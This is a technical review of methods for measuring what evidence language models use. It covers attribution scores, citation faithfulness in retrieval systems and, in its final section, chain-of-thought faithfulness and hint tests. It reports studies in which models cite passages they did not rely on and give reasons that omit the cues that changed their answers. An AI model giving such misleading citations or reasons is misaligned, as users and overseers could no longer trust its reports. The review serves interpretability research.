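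**An implausible edit may lead the model to disregard the text.** When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. One of Jeripity Venkata's random replacements named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Sun and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 suggest that a model that rejects such a claim might still accept a plausible falsehood. Replacements should therefore fit the type, period and setting of the original, and researchers should report results for plausible and implausible edits separately.

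**An input edit shows what the model would do with different input, but not which route it took.** In the version of the toy model where memory adds its 2 only when s is 0, the original margin is 5. Editing document A to give Munich lowers the margin to 1. This shift of 4 is smaller than the drop of 6 in the documents' own contribution because memory added 2 after the edit.

Combining edits can reveal some of this. Replacing Germany with an invented country makes memory unavailable, which lowers the margin from 7 to 5 in the ordinary toy model but leaves it at 5 in the backup version, where memory was adding nothing. But no set of edits can distinguish two models that respond identically to every input, such as Méloux and colleagues' circuits that compute the same output in different ways, so telling them apart requires internal measurements.

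### Auditing without access to the weights

An outside auditor can run these tests on a commercial model by sending prompts and reading the answers. Jeripity Venkata tested five models, three of them closed, with 9,970 calls for about $110. But the auditor must be able to edit one document and hold the others fixed, which is impossible if a company's search system chooses the documents and the auditor can only type questions.

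If the provider does not reveal the probabilities, an auditor has to count sampled answers, and small shifts take many runs to detect. When the toy model's margin falls from 7 to 5, the share of "Munich" answers rises from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 150. Noticing that change would take many hundreds of runs. Contradicting both documents would change almost every answer, so a few runs would be enough.

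With enough runs, the auditor can learn whether the answer depends on what a document states, and whether editing the document has a larger effect than a matched control. These tests don't show which of the model's components carried the information, or whether a backup component took over during the test.

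## How far the measures agree when run on the same model

When two measures disagree about the toy model, we can check its equations to see which one is right. Researchers usually can't do this for a trained model, but they can design a task in which they know what evidence the answer depends on, and then compare the measures against that evidence.

### A task with known evidence

Allchin built prompts from 32 short blocks, each storing one value under a key, followed by a query for the value of one key. Allchin trained five small transformers on these prompts, each with 10.7 million parameters and a different random seed, and then froze their weights.

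Masking a block stops every position outside it from attending to it in every layer. The block stays in the prompt, so the other tokens keep their positions. Overwriting the record with filler text gave the same result as masking in all 200 examples checked, so the result does not seem to be a side effect of the mask.

Attention and masking agree when only one record is relevant. In 99% of the examples that the models answered correctly, the block that held the answer received the most attention from the answer position.

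Attention and masking disagree when a prompt writes the same key several times and only the last value counts. It takes 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks to account for 90% of the attention, but the evidence sets found by masking average about 1.5 blocks. Allchin attributes this gap to attention retrieving everything that matches the key, after which later layers select the current value. The attention weights correctly show what the heads read, but most of those blocks do not affect the answer.

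Across a mixture of tasks, the blocks with the largest gradients included enough evidence for the answer in 83% of examples, compared with 92% for blocks chosen by masking.

### Chains of records

In a harder task, the first key's record gives a second key, the second key's record gives a third key, and the third key's record holds the value. The answer therefore depends on three blocks. Four of the five models learned this task almost perfectly.

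Allchin then trained selectors, small networks that choose three blocks before the model answers. The model can read only those blocks and the query. Some selectors were trained to imitate the model's attention from the answer position, and others were trained on the known evidence. The table shows the model's accuracy when a method chose the blocks directly and when a selector trained on that method's choices chose them. The ranges cover the four models.

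| Source of the choice | Chosen directly | Chosen by a trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the answer position | 41–98% | 36–98% |
| Attention traced back through the layers | 90–99% | 98–99% |
| Known evidence | 99–100% | 99–100% |

In the worst case, the selector trained on attention always kept the first and last records and never the middle one. The model had already followed the chain at earlier positions and in earlier layers, so the answer position did not need to attend to the middle record. The models' accuracy did not reveal this problem, because all four solved the task when they could read the whole prompt.

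The backward trace in the table fixes much of the problem. Like attention rollout, it multiplies attention weights along paths through the layers, but it keeps only the strongest path to each position instead of adding up all the paths. This prevents a large number of weak paths from outweighing the one that carries the answer. Rollout scored between 24% and 99% on the same task.

Tracing does not help with rewritten keys. The three blocks it selected still included an outdated value in 91 to 100% of examples. Tracing can show how information reached the answer position, but not whether later layers discarded it.

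### Redundant records

Planted copies of the answering record, which defeat single-block masking, also affect how consistent the measures are between training runs. Allchin scored how well the blocks chosen in different runs matched, with 1 meaning identical sets. As the number of copies rose from one to four, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.11 for blocks ranked by the effect of masking them, but rose from 0.81 to 0.90 for the set of all blocks that could each support the answer alone.

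None of the methods tested could handle evidence that was both redundant and chained. Allchin gave the models two separate chains that led to the same answer. Masking any one block left the other chain intact, and no single block contained a whole chain. The best masking method found a complete chain in at most 11% of examples for any model, and attention did so in at most 27%. A search for sufficient blocks often stopped at the last record of a chain, because the model could use the copying shortcut described earlier.

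### Pretrained models

Allchin repeated the tests on pretrained models, using records such as "The code for NARO is 4821". Later records updated some of the earlier ones. In the three models below, masking the current record changed every correct answer, while masking a random record changed at most 1%. But an outdated record often received more attention than the current one.

| Model | Correct answers | Outdated record got more attention | Same, if no outdated record came first |
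|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 43% | 29% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 72% | 65% |

The last column corrects for the attention sink on the first record. The sink also explains much of the poor performance of selectors trained on attention. When such a selector chose two of 32 records, accuracy on updated facts in Qwen2.5-3B was 25%. After Allchin excluded the first record, accuracy rose to 97%, the same as for a selector trained on the known evidence. On facts stated only once, the correction raised accuracy from 31% to 71%, compared with 97% for the selector trained on the known evidence.

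The backward trace's earlier result did not hold on questions that needed two linked records. Averaged attention and the trace each kept both records in at most 10% of the examples the models had solved. A single attention head, chosen for its performance on other examples, kept both in 39 to 71%, so averaging over heads had hidden much of the relevant attention.

### Several measures of one effect

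Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, applied several measures to study how prompt order affects accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Across 21 models and four datasets, average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them. In these models, each position can attend only to earlier ones, so information from the passage cannot reach options that come before it. Models without this restriction showed almost no gap.

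| Measure | What Ok and Lee did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Computed the passage's share of input-times-gradient scores | 80% with the passage first, 34% with it last |
| Deletion | Removed the passage when it came last | Accuracy barely changed |
| Blocked attention | Stopped the options from reading a passage that came first | Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5% |
| Activation patching | Gave the options their activations from the passage-first prompt | Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5% |
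| Input edit | Repeated the options after the passage | Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.8% |

All five results support the same explanation, which makes it more convincing than any single result would. The size of the effect differs from one result to another.

Patching recovered only about 40% of the gap. Ok and Lee patched only the options, and only from the middle layers onwards, so the rest of the gap does not necessarily have another cause.

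Blocking attention lowered scores by 26.8 points, more than the whole gap of 14.7. Models with blocked attention did worse than models given the passage last, although the options could not attend directly to the passage in either case. Some of the drop therefore probably came from the block itself, which creates an attention pattern absent from the models' training.

The gradient and deletion results can both be right, even though a passage with a third of the attribution seems to make no difference to accuracy. Gradients measure how sensitive an output is to small changes, while accuracy counts only correct answers. If deleting the passage corrects some answers and spoils as many others, average accuracy stays the same although the model used the passage.

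### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For most prompts, researchers don't know which evidence the model used, so they score explanations by their effect on the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, introduced two scores that later work adopted widely:

comprehensiveness = P(answer | full input) − P(answer | input without the highlighted part)

sufficiency = P(answer | full input) − P(answer | highlighted part only)

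A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted words should hurt the prediction, and a sufficiency score near 0, because those words should be enough. (Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency.)

In the toy model, highlighting document A gives 0 for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because A is sufficient but not necessary. Highlighting A and B together raises comprehensiveness to 0.27, since removing both lowers the probability of Berlin from 99.9% to 73%. Highlighting the bread recipe gives a sufficiency of 0.27 but a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as for A. Comprehensiveness alone, like leave-one-out, therefore can't be used to distinguish a redundant document from an irrelevant one.

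Both scores also depend on the model's confidence in incomplete inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that changing this confidence can raise the scores while the predictions and explanations for full inputs stay the same, so a better score does not always mean a better explanation.

### Scores that reward keeping more words

Deleting words can produce strange text, so some researchers use a softer version of these scores. It keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and replaces the vectors of the other words with zeros. It therefore keeps more words when an attribution method gives every word a high score.

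Huang and Chan (2026) measured this bias on film reviews in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Random scores kept about 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept about 20. Soft sufficiency, where higher is better, was 0.132 for the random scores and 0.086 to 0.089 for those gradient methods, because the random scores let the model see more of the review.

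Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a single power, which they choose for each method so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.4 gives 0.64 and 0.16, which keeps their order but lowers their average from 0.6 to 0.4.

After the correction, random scores came last on average for sufficiency, as they should, and no method was clearly best. For comprehensiveness, however, random scores matched or beat three of the eight real methods in each of the two models tested. Either those methods identify important words poorly or the corrected score still does not measure importance well.

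### Comparison with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build a random baseline into the score itself. Their method keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and computes

retention = (score with those tokens − score with no input) / (score with the full input − score with no input)

In their example, a model classifies a film review as positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only the highlighted words and 0.50 with no input, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. The method then repeats the calculation with 50 random token sets of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. Unnatural text affects both the explanation and the random sets, so it should distort the win rate less than it distorts a raw score.

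Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients in seven models on four English tasks. When they deleted the remaining tokens, 18 of the 56 combinations of method, model and task had win rates below 50%, a result they call anti-faithful. That label is too strong for the 16 that had win rates above 40%.

The choice of intervention mattered more. When Basu and Chakraborty tested attention in Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence implies another, attention's win rate was 86.4% when they deleted the other tokens and 42.6% when they replaced them with text from other examples. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both win rates were about 77%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from both interventions and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence.

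They also compared the highlighted tokens with words that people had marked as reasons for the correct label. In three models, this overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in either direction). Agreement with people is a poor substitute for a test of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction implies. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a reason to expect this in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They trained a model on reading-comprehension questions, and it kept 64% of its original answers when they removed the questions. A person would need the question to answer, so a faithful explanation of this model could look absurd to people.

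### Whether the grading is circular

Ju and colleagues also object to grading explanations by altering the input. Deleting the top-ranked word and measuring the change is an attribution method called leave-one-out, so an explanation may score well because it resembles leave-one-out rather than because it is faithful to the model.

They showed this on film-review sentences by comparing leave-one-out with two other methods: Marg, which averages over likely replacements for a word, and HEDGE, which replaces the rest of the sentence with padding. Higher numbers in the table are better.

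| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method ranked first on the test most like its own procedure, so a researcher could make any of them rank first by choosing the test.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that leave-one-out gets the best possible result on two common tests, one of which checks how well the scores match the effects of deleting single words. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they searched for the word ranking with the best combined score. On film reviews, the search reached 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the best existing method and 0.48 for integrated gradients. They argue for using the tests this way rather than rejecting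 them, since anyone who accepts a score as the definition of a good explanation has reason to search for the explanation that maximises it. Their search also did well on most other tests, so it had not simply exploited one score.

The best reply to the circularity objection is that an attribution should predict the effect of an intervention, so comparing the two is not circular if the prediction is made first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test ContextCite this way. They add up the scores of the sources in a random subset, use the total to predict how probable the response will be with only those sources, and check how well the predicted and actual rankings agree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a stricter version of this test in its definition of an interpretable model. The predicted change must be within a fixed tolerance of the observed one, and the intervention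 must be of a kind that the model's training supports.

The second condition matters because a model's response to unfamiliar inputs can mislead. *AttributionLab* (2023) ranked attribution methods on artificial image models for which the evidence used was known. Rankings based on altering the images matched the true ranking much less closely when the alterations affected the model merely because they were unlike its training data.

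The reply justifies using interventions as the standard, but which intervention to use depends on the question. Deleting document A shows what happens if a search system fails to find it, and editing document A shows what happens if it contains false information.

### Errors and different questions

Disagreement between two measures is evidence of an error only if both estimate the same quantity. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends stating that quantity as an average over specified sets of inputs and interventions. The output also needs specifying, for example as the margin between two answers.

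Attribution patching should agree with activation patching by this standard, because it estimates the effects that activation patching measures. The low rank it gave the GPT-2 head in Zhang and Wang's study was therefore an error. Its errors are not always serious. In Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found that the estimates closely matched the sizes of the measured effects and identified most of the heads with large effects, but ranked the remaining heads less accurately.

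Some apparent disagreements are only noise. Asiaee found differences between methods on GPT-2's name task that the data were too limited to support.

Attention weights do not estimate the effect of any intervention, so it is a mistake to treat a large weight on an outdated record as evidence that the answer depends on that record. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds this pattern across interpretability research, where papers often describe correlations in causal terms.

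The measures also disagree because they test different things, such as whether a record is necessary or sufficient for the answer. Trinh and colleagues conclude that existing attribution methods fail when a document repeats information the model already has. A score of 0 for such a document is correct as a measure of whether the document was necessary, but not of whether the model used it.

The choice of which output to measure can matter as much as the choice of intervention. Allchin ranked records in Qwen2.5-7B by the effect of removing each one, then kept only the top record. When the ranking used the probability of the correct answer, 67% of the model's answers stayed the same. When it used the change in all the next-word probabilities, 25% did. Removing a record can greatly change those probabilities while having little effect on the answer.

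Some disagreements are hard to classify. The win rates of 86.4% and 42.6% in Llama-3.2 come from two different interventions, so both can be correct. But researchers use them to infer how the model behaves on the original text, and at least one must be misleading about that. Allchin found a smaller conflict of this kind even when the evidence was known. When a selector chose the records for Gemma-2-9B on updated facts, accuracy was 99% if masking hid the other records and 73% if invented records replaced them. The invented records could distract the model, so the second test measured its resistance to distraction as well as the quality of the selection.

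## Claims that an answer is grounded in its sources

A developer who calls an answer "grounded in its sources" may mean that the cited document contains the answer, or that the model got the answer from that document. Anyone can check the first claim by reading the document, but the second concerns how the model produced the answer, and no single measure establishes that.

### Four claims about a citation

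Suppose the toy model answers "Berlin" and cites document A. The developer could be making any of four claims:

| Claim | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| A supports the answer | A states or implies that Berlin is the capital | A does neither |
| The model read A | Activations at later positions change when A's contents change | Those activations stay the same |
| A affected the answer | Editing A's claim shifts the margin more than a matched edit does | No edit to A shifts the margin, even when the other sources are missing |
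| The answer came from A alone | A affected the answer, and no other source could have supplied it | Another source also contributed |

The last three claims get progressively stronger, since a document can't affect an answer unless the model reads the document. Support is separate, because a model can rely on a document that doesn't support its answer.

Attention weights are evidence only that the model read a document. Ablation, activation patching and input edits can show that the document affected the answer. If removing a document doesn't change the answer, the document may still have affected it, because the same information may be available elsewhere.

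In the toy model, A supports the answer and affects it, but the answer does not come from A alone, because memory also contributes.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. They call it faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is among those the system retrieved.
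2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A faithful citation therefore combines the first and third claims in the table. The answer does not have to come from that document alone.

Wallat and colleagues' example also concerns the capital of Germany. One document states that it is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the first document is correct even if the model post-rationalized, which is their term for answering from memory and then looking for a document that agrees. A model that cited the nightlife document merely because it contains the word "Berlin" would be post-rationalizing and citing incorrectly.

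Two tests follow from the definition of a faithful citation. First, if someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, such as from memory. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the citation was unfaithful. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

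### What "up to 57%" counts

Wallat and colleagues based an experiment on the second test. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations, and questions from Natural Questions:

1. The model answered each question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a cited statement, usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor Penguin", and added it to the end of another passage.
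3. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that statement.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. These citation rates appear to cover only the reruns in which the answer repeated the original statement, which happened in only 63 to 70% of reruns.

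The 57% is therefore the share of altered passages that were cited in the variant where this happened most. It is not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of citations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as a general rate for current retrieval systems.

The variants also differ in how misleading the altered passage is. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor Penguin" could look like real support for an answer about the largest penguin, but a random passage with the same ending could not. This difference may explain much of the gap between 57% and 12%. Wallat and colleagues add that their test assumes the inserted text does not change how the model reaches its answer, which only internal measurements could confirm.

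### The planting probe with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to answer from five numbered passages and end each sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters, added them to the end of a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, and ran the model again.

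In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

The control is a run without the planted words:

effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

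In this variant, removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The model always picks its most probable token, so it repeats the original answer, which did not cite the passage. The control rate is therefore 0.

| Dataset | Citations that moved to the planted passage | Without planted words |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 0% |
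| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 0% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 0% |

The control matters more in another variant, where Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. All the original answers cited that passage, because the researchers chose a passage that was already cited. After the planting, 79 to 90% of the new answers cited it somewhere, so planting lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. Without the control, 79 to 90% would look like a very high rate of post-rationalization.

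When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, though three of the four datasets had too few questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the original statement, so this artefact may not explain their 55%.

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained them from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct final answers. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model. Only R-Search followed them significantly more often, and only on RAGTruth (5.9% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the original model).

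The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. The result is plausible because training on correct answers does not directly teach a model to cite the passage it used. However, it may not hold when the agents run their own searches, as they had learned to do, because the study gave them fixed passages.

### What a moved citation shows

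Khan and Bhuyan's experiment does not test whether the model used the plot summary, though they describe it as a source that the model did not use. In the second run, the model could have taken the answer from the article, from memory or from the planted words. They acknowledge that the planted words were in the passage, so a model told to answer only from the passages might cite that passage because of that instruction. They did not check how often this happened.

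Four words changed the citation but not the answer, so the citation is poor evidence of which passage the model relied on. The model may still have relied on the article in the first run. A direct test would be to replace Ledger's name in the article with another actor's and check whether the answer changes.

A stable citation doesn't prove reliance either. A model could answer every question from memory, then carefully choose the best supporting passage to cite. It would rarely follow planted words, yet none of its answers would depend on the passages. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising models during training for following planted words. This could make citations more accurate without making the model rely more on its sources.

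Research on how models decide to cite gives another reason to treat citing and answering separately. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) applied activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B. They compared prompts containing a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", with prompts containing an irrelevant one. They measured the margin between starting a citation and ending the sentence, rather than the margin between two answers.

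Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The question's text was identical in both prompts, but patching the activation at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation. The activation at the answer was not among the most influential, as it should have been if citing depended on how the model had reached its answer. Amplifying by 20% the components that favoured citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

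van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer. Their results show that the citation can change while the answer stays the same, but they did not identify the components that produce the answer, so the two processes may still overlap. They tested one model, mostly with a single document in the prompt. Their instructions also told the model to cite only relevant documents, and matching names is a reasonable, if shallow, way to judge relevance.

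### Detectors that read activations

Other researchers try to detect ungrounded answers from the model's activations. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *ReDeEP*, compute two kinds of score for each token that the model writes:

- **Context score.** For each attention head, the method selects the 10% of context tokens with the most attention. It averages their final-layer vectors and measures how similar the result is to the vector for the new token.
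- **Memory score.** The method converts the residual stream into next-word probabilities before and after an MLP, and measures how much they changed.

It then combines the scores from selected heads and MLPs:

hallucination score = α × sum of memory scores − β × sum of context scores

Here α and β are positive weights fitted to labelled examples. A high score suggests that the model is adding a lot from memory and using little from the context.

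These scores are only proxies for the two sources. If the model recalls "Berlin" from memory while a head attends to "Berlin" in document A, the two vectors may be similar, which would make the context score high even if the document had no effect. An MLP can also change the next-word probabilities by processing information from the context rather than recalling a fact.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) measures four quantities at the token that gives the cited document's number: how well the token matches the source text the attention heads attend to, how much attention goes to the first token of the prompt, how large the MLPs' updates are, and whether those updates point in the same direction as the attention updates.

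Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, build an attribution graph for each answer, with tokens as points and weighted arrows showing each token's contributions to later tokens. They replace the MLPs with simpler substitutes and hold the attention weights fixed so that these contributions add up. On three question-answering datasets, the graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a few central tokens. A classifier used the graphs to predict whether an answer was correct.

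The three detectors were trained on different labels, none of which records whether the model used a document:

| Detector | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | Whether the response contains claims that the documents contradict or do not support | AUC of 0.73–0.82 on RAGTruth and 0.69–0.84 on Dolly |
| FACTUM | Whether the cited document supports the sentence, as judged by a larger model | AUC of up to 0.74 |
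| Attribution graphs | Whether the answer is correct, as judged by another model | 11.5% more accurate than asking the model to judge its own answer |

On RAGTruth, ReDeEP's best version beat the best competing method's AUC (area under the ROC curve) by less than 0.02. For comparison with FACTUM's best result, ReDeEP's scores reached 0.54 in the same type of classifier, but a simple measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.67. Only a third of the citations that FACTUM flagged were unsupported, so it would raise many false alarms.

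The detectors' results also conflict about what the model's memory does. ReDeEP associates large contributions from late MLPs with unsupported claims, whereas Dassen and colleagues found larger MLP updates at correct citations. They suggest that memory may be reinforcing what the document states. The two studies measured different things at different tokens, so both could be right, but a large MLP contribution is not a reliable sign that an answer is ungrounded.

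Correctness can be a misleading label for faithfulness, because a model can use its sources and still answer wrongly. Guo and colleagues call wrong answers "unfaithful", but when the retrieved passages included distractors, wrong answers relied more on wording from those passages than correct answers did.

Guo and colleagues then strengthened attention to the question and weakened early attention to the retrieved text. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. Because they made several changes at once, the gain may not come from the weaker attention to the retrieved text. But the result shows that answers can become more accurate without the model relying more on the documents.

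Some causal evidence supports ReDeEP. Adding noise to the attention of its selected heads, or amplifying its selected MLPs, reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to other components did. This shows that the selected components matter on average, but not that the score correctly identifies the source of a particular answer. To show that a detector measures whether a model used a document, researchers would have to establish by intervention whether answers depend on the document, then test the detector on those answers. Monea and colleagues' classifier for Fakepedia comes close, but its labels come only from cases where the text and the model's memory conflict.

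### Agents that inspect evidence

An agent chooses which files and records to open, so its log shows what evidence it had. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), a benchmark for database agents, uses such logs to check whether agents investigated the faults they diagnosed. It introduces a fault into a data pipeline, so the correct diagnosis and a path of evidence leading to it are known.

In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because the pipeline used the previous day's exchange rates. One agent inspects the exchange rates and the payments that depend on them, and identifies this cause. Another looks only at the dashboard figure and a log, and guesses the same cause. Both are correct, but the benchmark counts only the first diagnosis as grounded because the second agent inspected less than half of the evidence path.

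Seven commercial models found the correct cause in 48% of cases on average. On average, 18% of a model's correct diagnoses were ungrounded by this standard. Training an open model with a reward for inspecting the evidence raised the grounded share of its correct diagnoses from 83.7% to 94.6%, and its accuracy from 29.2% to 36.7%.

An agent can open a record without its diagnosis depending on it. To test this, Kwok and colleagues reran 55 tasks with one model and hid each piece of evidence on the path when the agent first opened it. Of 17 correct diagnoses that the benchmark had counted as grounded, two changed, and none of the three ungrounded ones did. The agent may have found the same information elsewhere, and the researchers did not measure how often diagnoses change between ordinary reruns. This small sample gives little sign that grounded diagnoses usually depended on the records the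 agent opened.

An ungrounded diagnosis can also depend on evidence outside the accepted path. All 75 ungrounded correct diagnoses came from tasks with an explicit error, and some error messages named the faulty column. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the description of the problem with a generic one and withheld the logs. The share of GPT-5-mini's diagnoses that were correct but ungrounded fell from 15% to 0%, and its accuracy fell from 35% to 10%. The agent apparently relied on clues in the messages, so it can be misleading to call such answers lucky guesses, as the benchmark does.

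### When the source and memory agree

The strongest claim is that an answer came from a document alone. This is hardest to establish when the document and the model's memory agree, because both may then contribute to the answer, as they do in the toy model.

*NanoKnow* (2026) found that a small language model was more accurate on questions whose answers appeared in its training data, even when the prompt included a document containing the answer. Memory probably helped the model use the document, although those questions may also have been easier in other ways.

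Classifiers trained on activations do not solve the problem. Brink and colleagues' classifiers were 92 to 99% accurate on two further datasets, but their training included no examples in which both context and memory were available as sources. Brink and colleagues therefore say that the classifiers predict the dominant source, so a label of "context" would not rule out a contribution from memory.

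Researchers can also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues did this after their models answered questions such as "What is the capital of France?" When the document stated the correct answer, the models nearly always named the document as their source, although they could also answer from memory.

The researchers then tested what determined these reports. On their main task, removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the report. They also copied in the stored keys and values for the question and answer from a run that had a different document but the same question and answer text. Every report then matched the run the copied values came from. The models were therefore using information stored while they answered, rather than rereading the document.

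This makes the reports more informative than a guess made afterwards, but they may still be inaccurate. The stored information might record that the model used the document, or only that a supporting document was present, and Afendulev and colleagues could not tell which.

The evidence is clearest for facts that the model could not have learned in training, such as those in a private or newly written document. If the model cannot answer without the document but answers correctly with it, the answer did not come from memory. If no other document in the prompt states the fact, this is good evidence for the strongest claim. For well-known facts, a developer can usually show only that the document affected the answer.

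### Whether users need faithful citations

A reader checking a single fact needs only a correct citation. If a reliable document states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the reader has good evidence for it, however the model reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation. That would be more faithful, but the reader would lose a useful document. A system could keep the link and label it as supporting the answer rather than as the answer's source.

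Wallat and colleagues argue that correctness is not enough in law and medicine, where the documents can be too complex for readers to check easily. They may treat a citation as a sign that the model worked from the document. But the paper's definition of faithfulness includes correctness, so someone still has to check that the document supports the statement, because a model can use a document and misinterpret it.

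Faithfulness matters more to whoever runs the system, because it affects what happens when the documents change. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes scoring cited documents by leave-one-out. This test would reject a citation to document A whenever document B states the same fact, and it does not show whether the model would follow a new version of A.

Suppose an airline's chatbot cites the refund policy but gives the 90-day deadline from memory. Its answers are correct until the airline shortens the deadline to 30 days, after which it could keep telling customers that they have 90. The airline can test for this in advance by giving the chatbot a copy of the policy with a different deadline and checking whether its answers change.

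## Claims that a model is honest about its reasons

Besides citing sources, many models write out their reasoning before the final answer, which is called a chain of thought. A developer who calls a model honest about its reasons claims at least that this reasoning matches what produced the answer. Researchers test this claim by measuring what influenced the answer and then comparing the result with what the model wrote.

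### Incomplete, unfaithful and dishonest reasons

If someone adds a note to the Berlin prompt saying that a colleague prefers Munich, the toy model's margin falls from 7 to −1 and its answer changes to "Munich". The table uses this case and the original prompt to distinguish three faults that a stated reason can have.

| Fault | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The model answers "Berlin" and credits document A, but leaves out document B and memory | Something else also affected the answer |
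| Unfaithful | The note changes the answer to "Munich", and the reasoning credits the city's size | The stated reason had no effect, and something else did |
| Dishonest | The same reasoning, while the model internally represents that the note decided the answer | The representation exists, and the model wrote something that conflicts with it |

An incomplete reason can still be faithful, depending on what it leaves out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful chain of thought to name every critical cause of the answer, but not every internal computation. By that standard, the reasoning doesn't have to describe what a single attention head did, but it must mention the note that decided the answer.

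A model that gives a wrong or incomplete reason is dishonest only if it also represents what really influenced its answer. The toy model cannot meet this condition, since nothing in its two equations represents its own workings. A trained model may not meet it either. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with shortcuts that resemble a lookup table. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits without mentioning the shortcuts. The model may have learned that description from textbooks and have no internal record of its own method, so the omission is not evidence of dishonesty.

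### The hint test

The usual test of written reasoning is a counterfactual edit with one more step. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to that option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

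The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all answers changed to the cued option

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, they ordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

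Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, acknowledge cues more often than other models. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The same year, James Chua and Owain Evans found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model.

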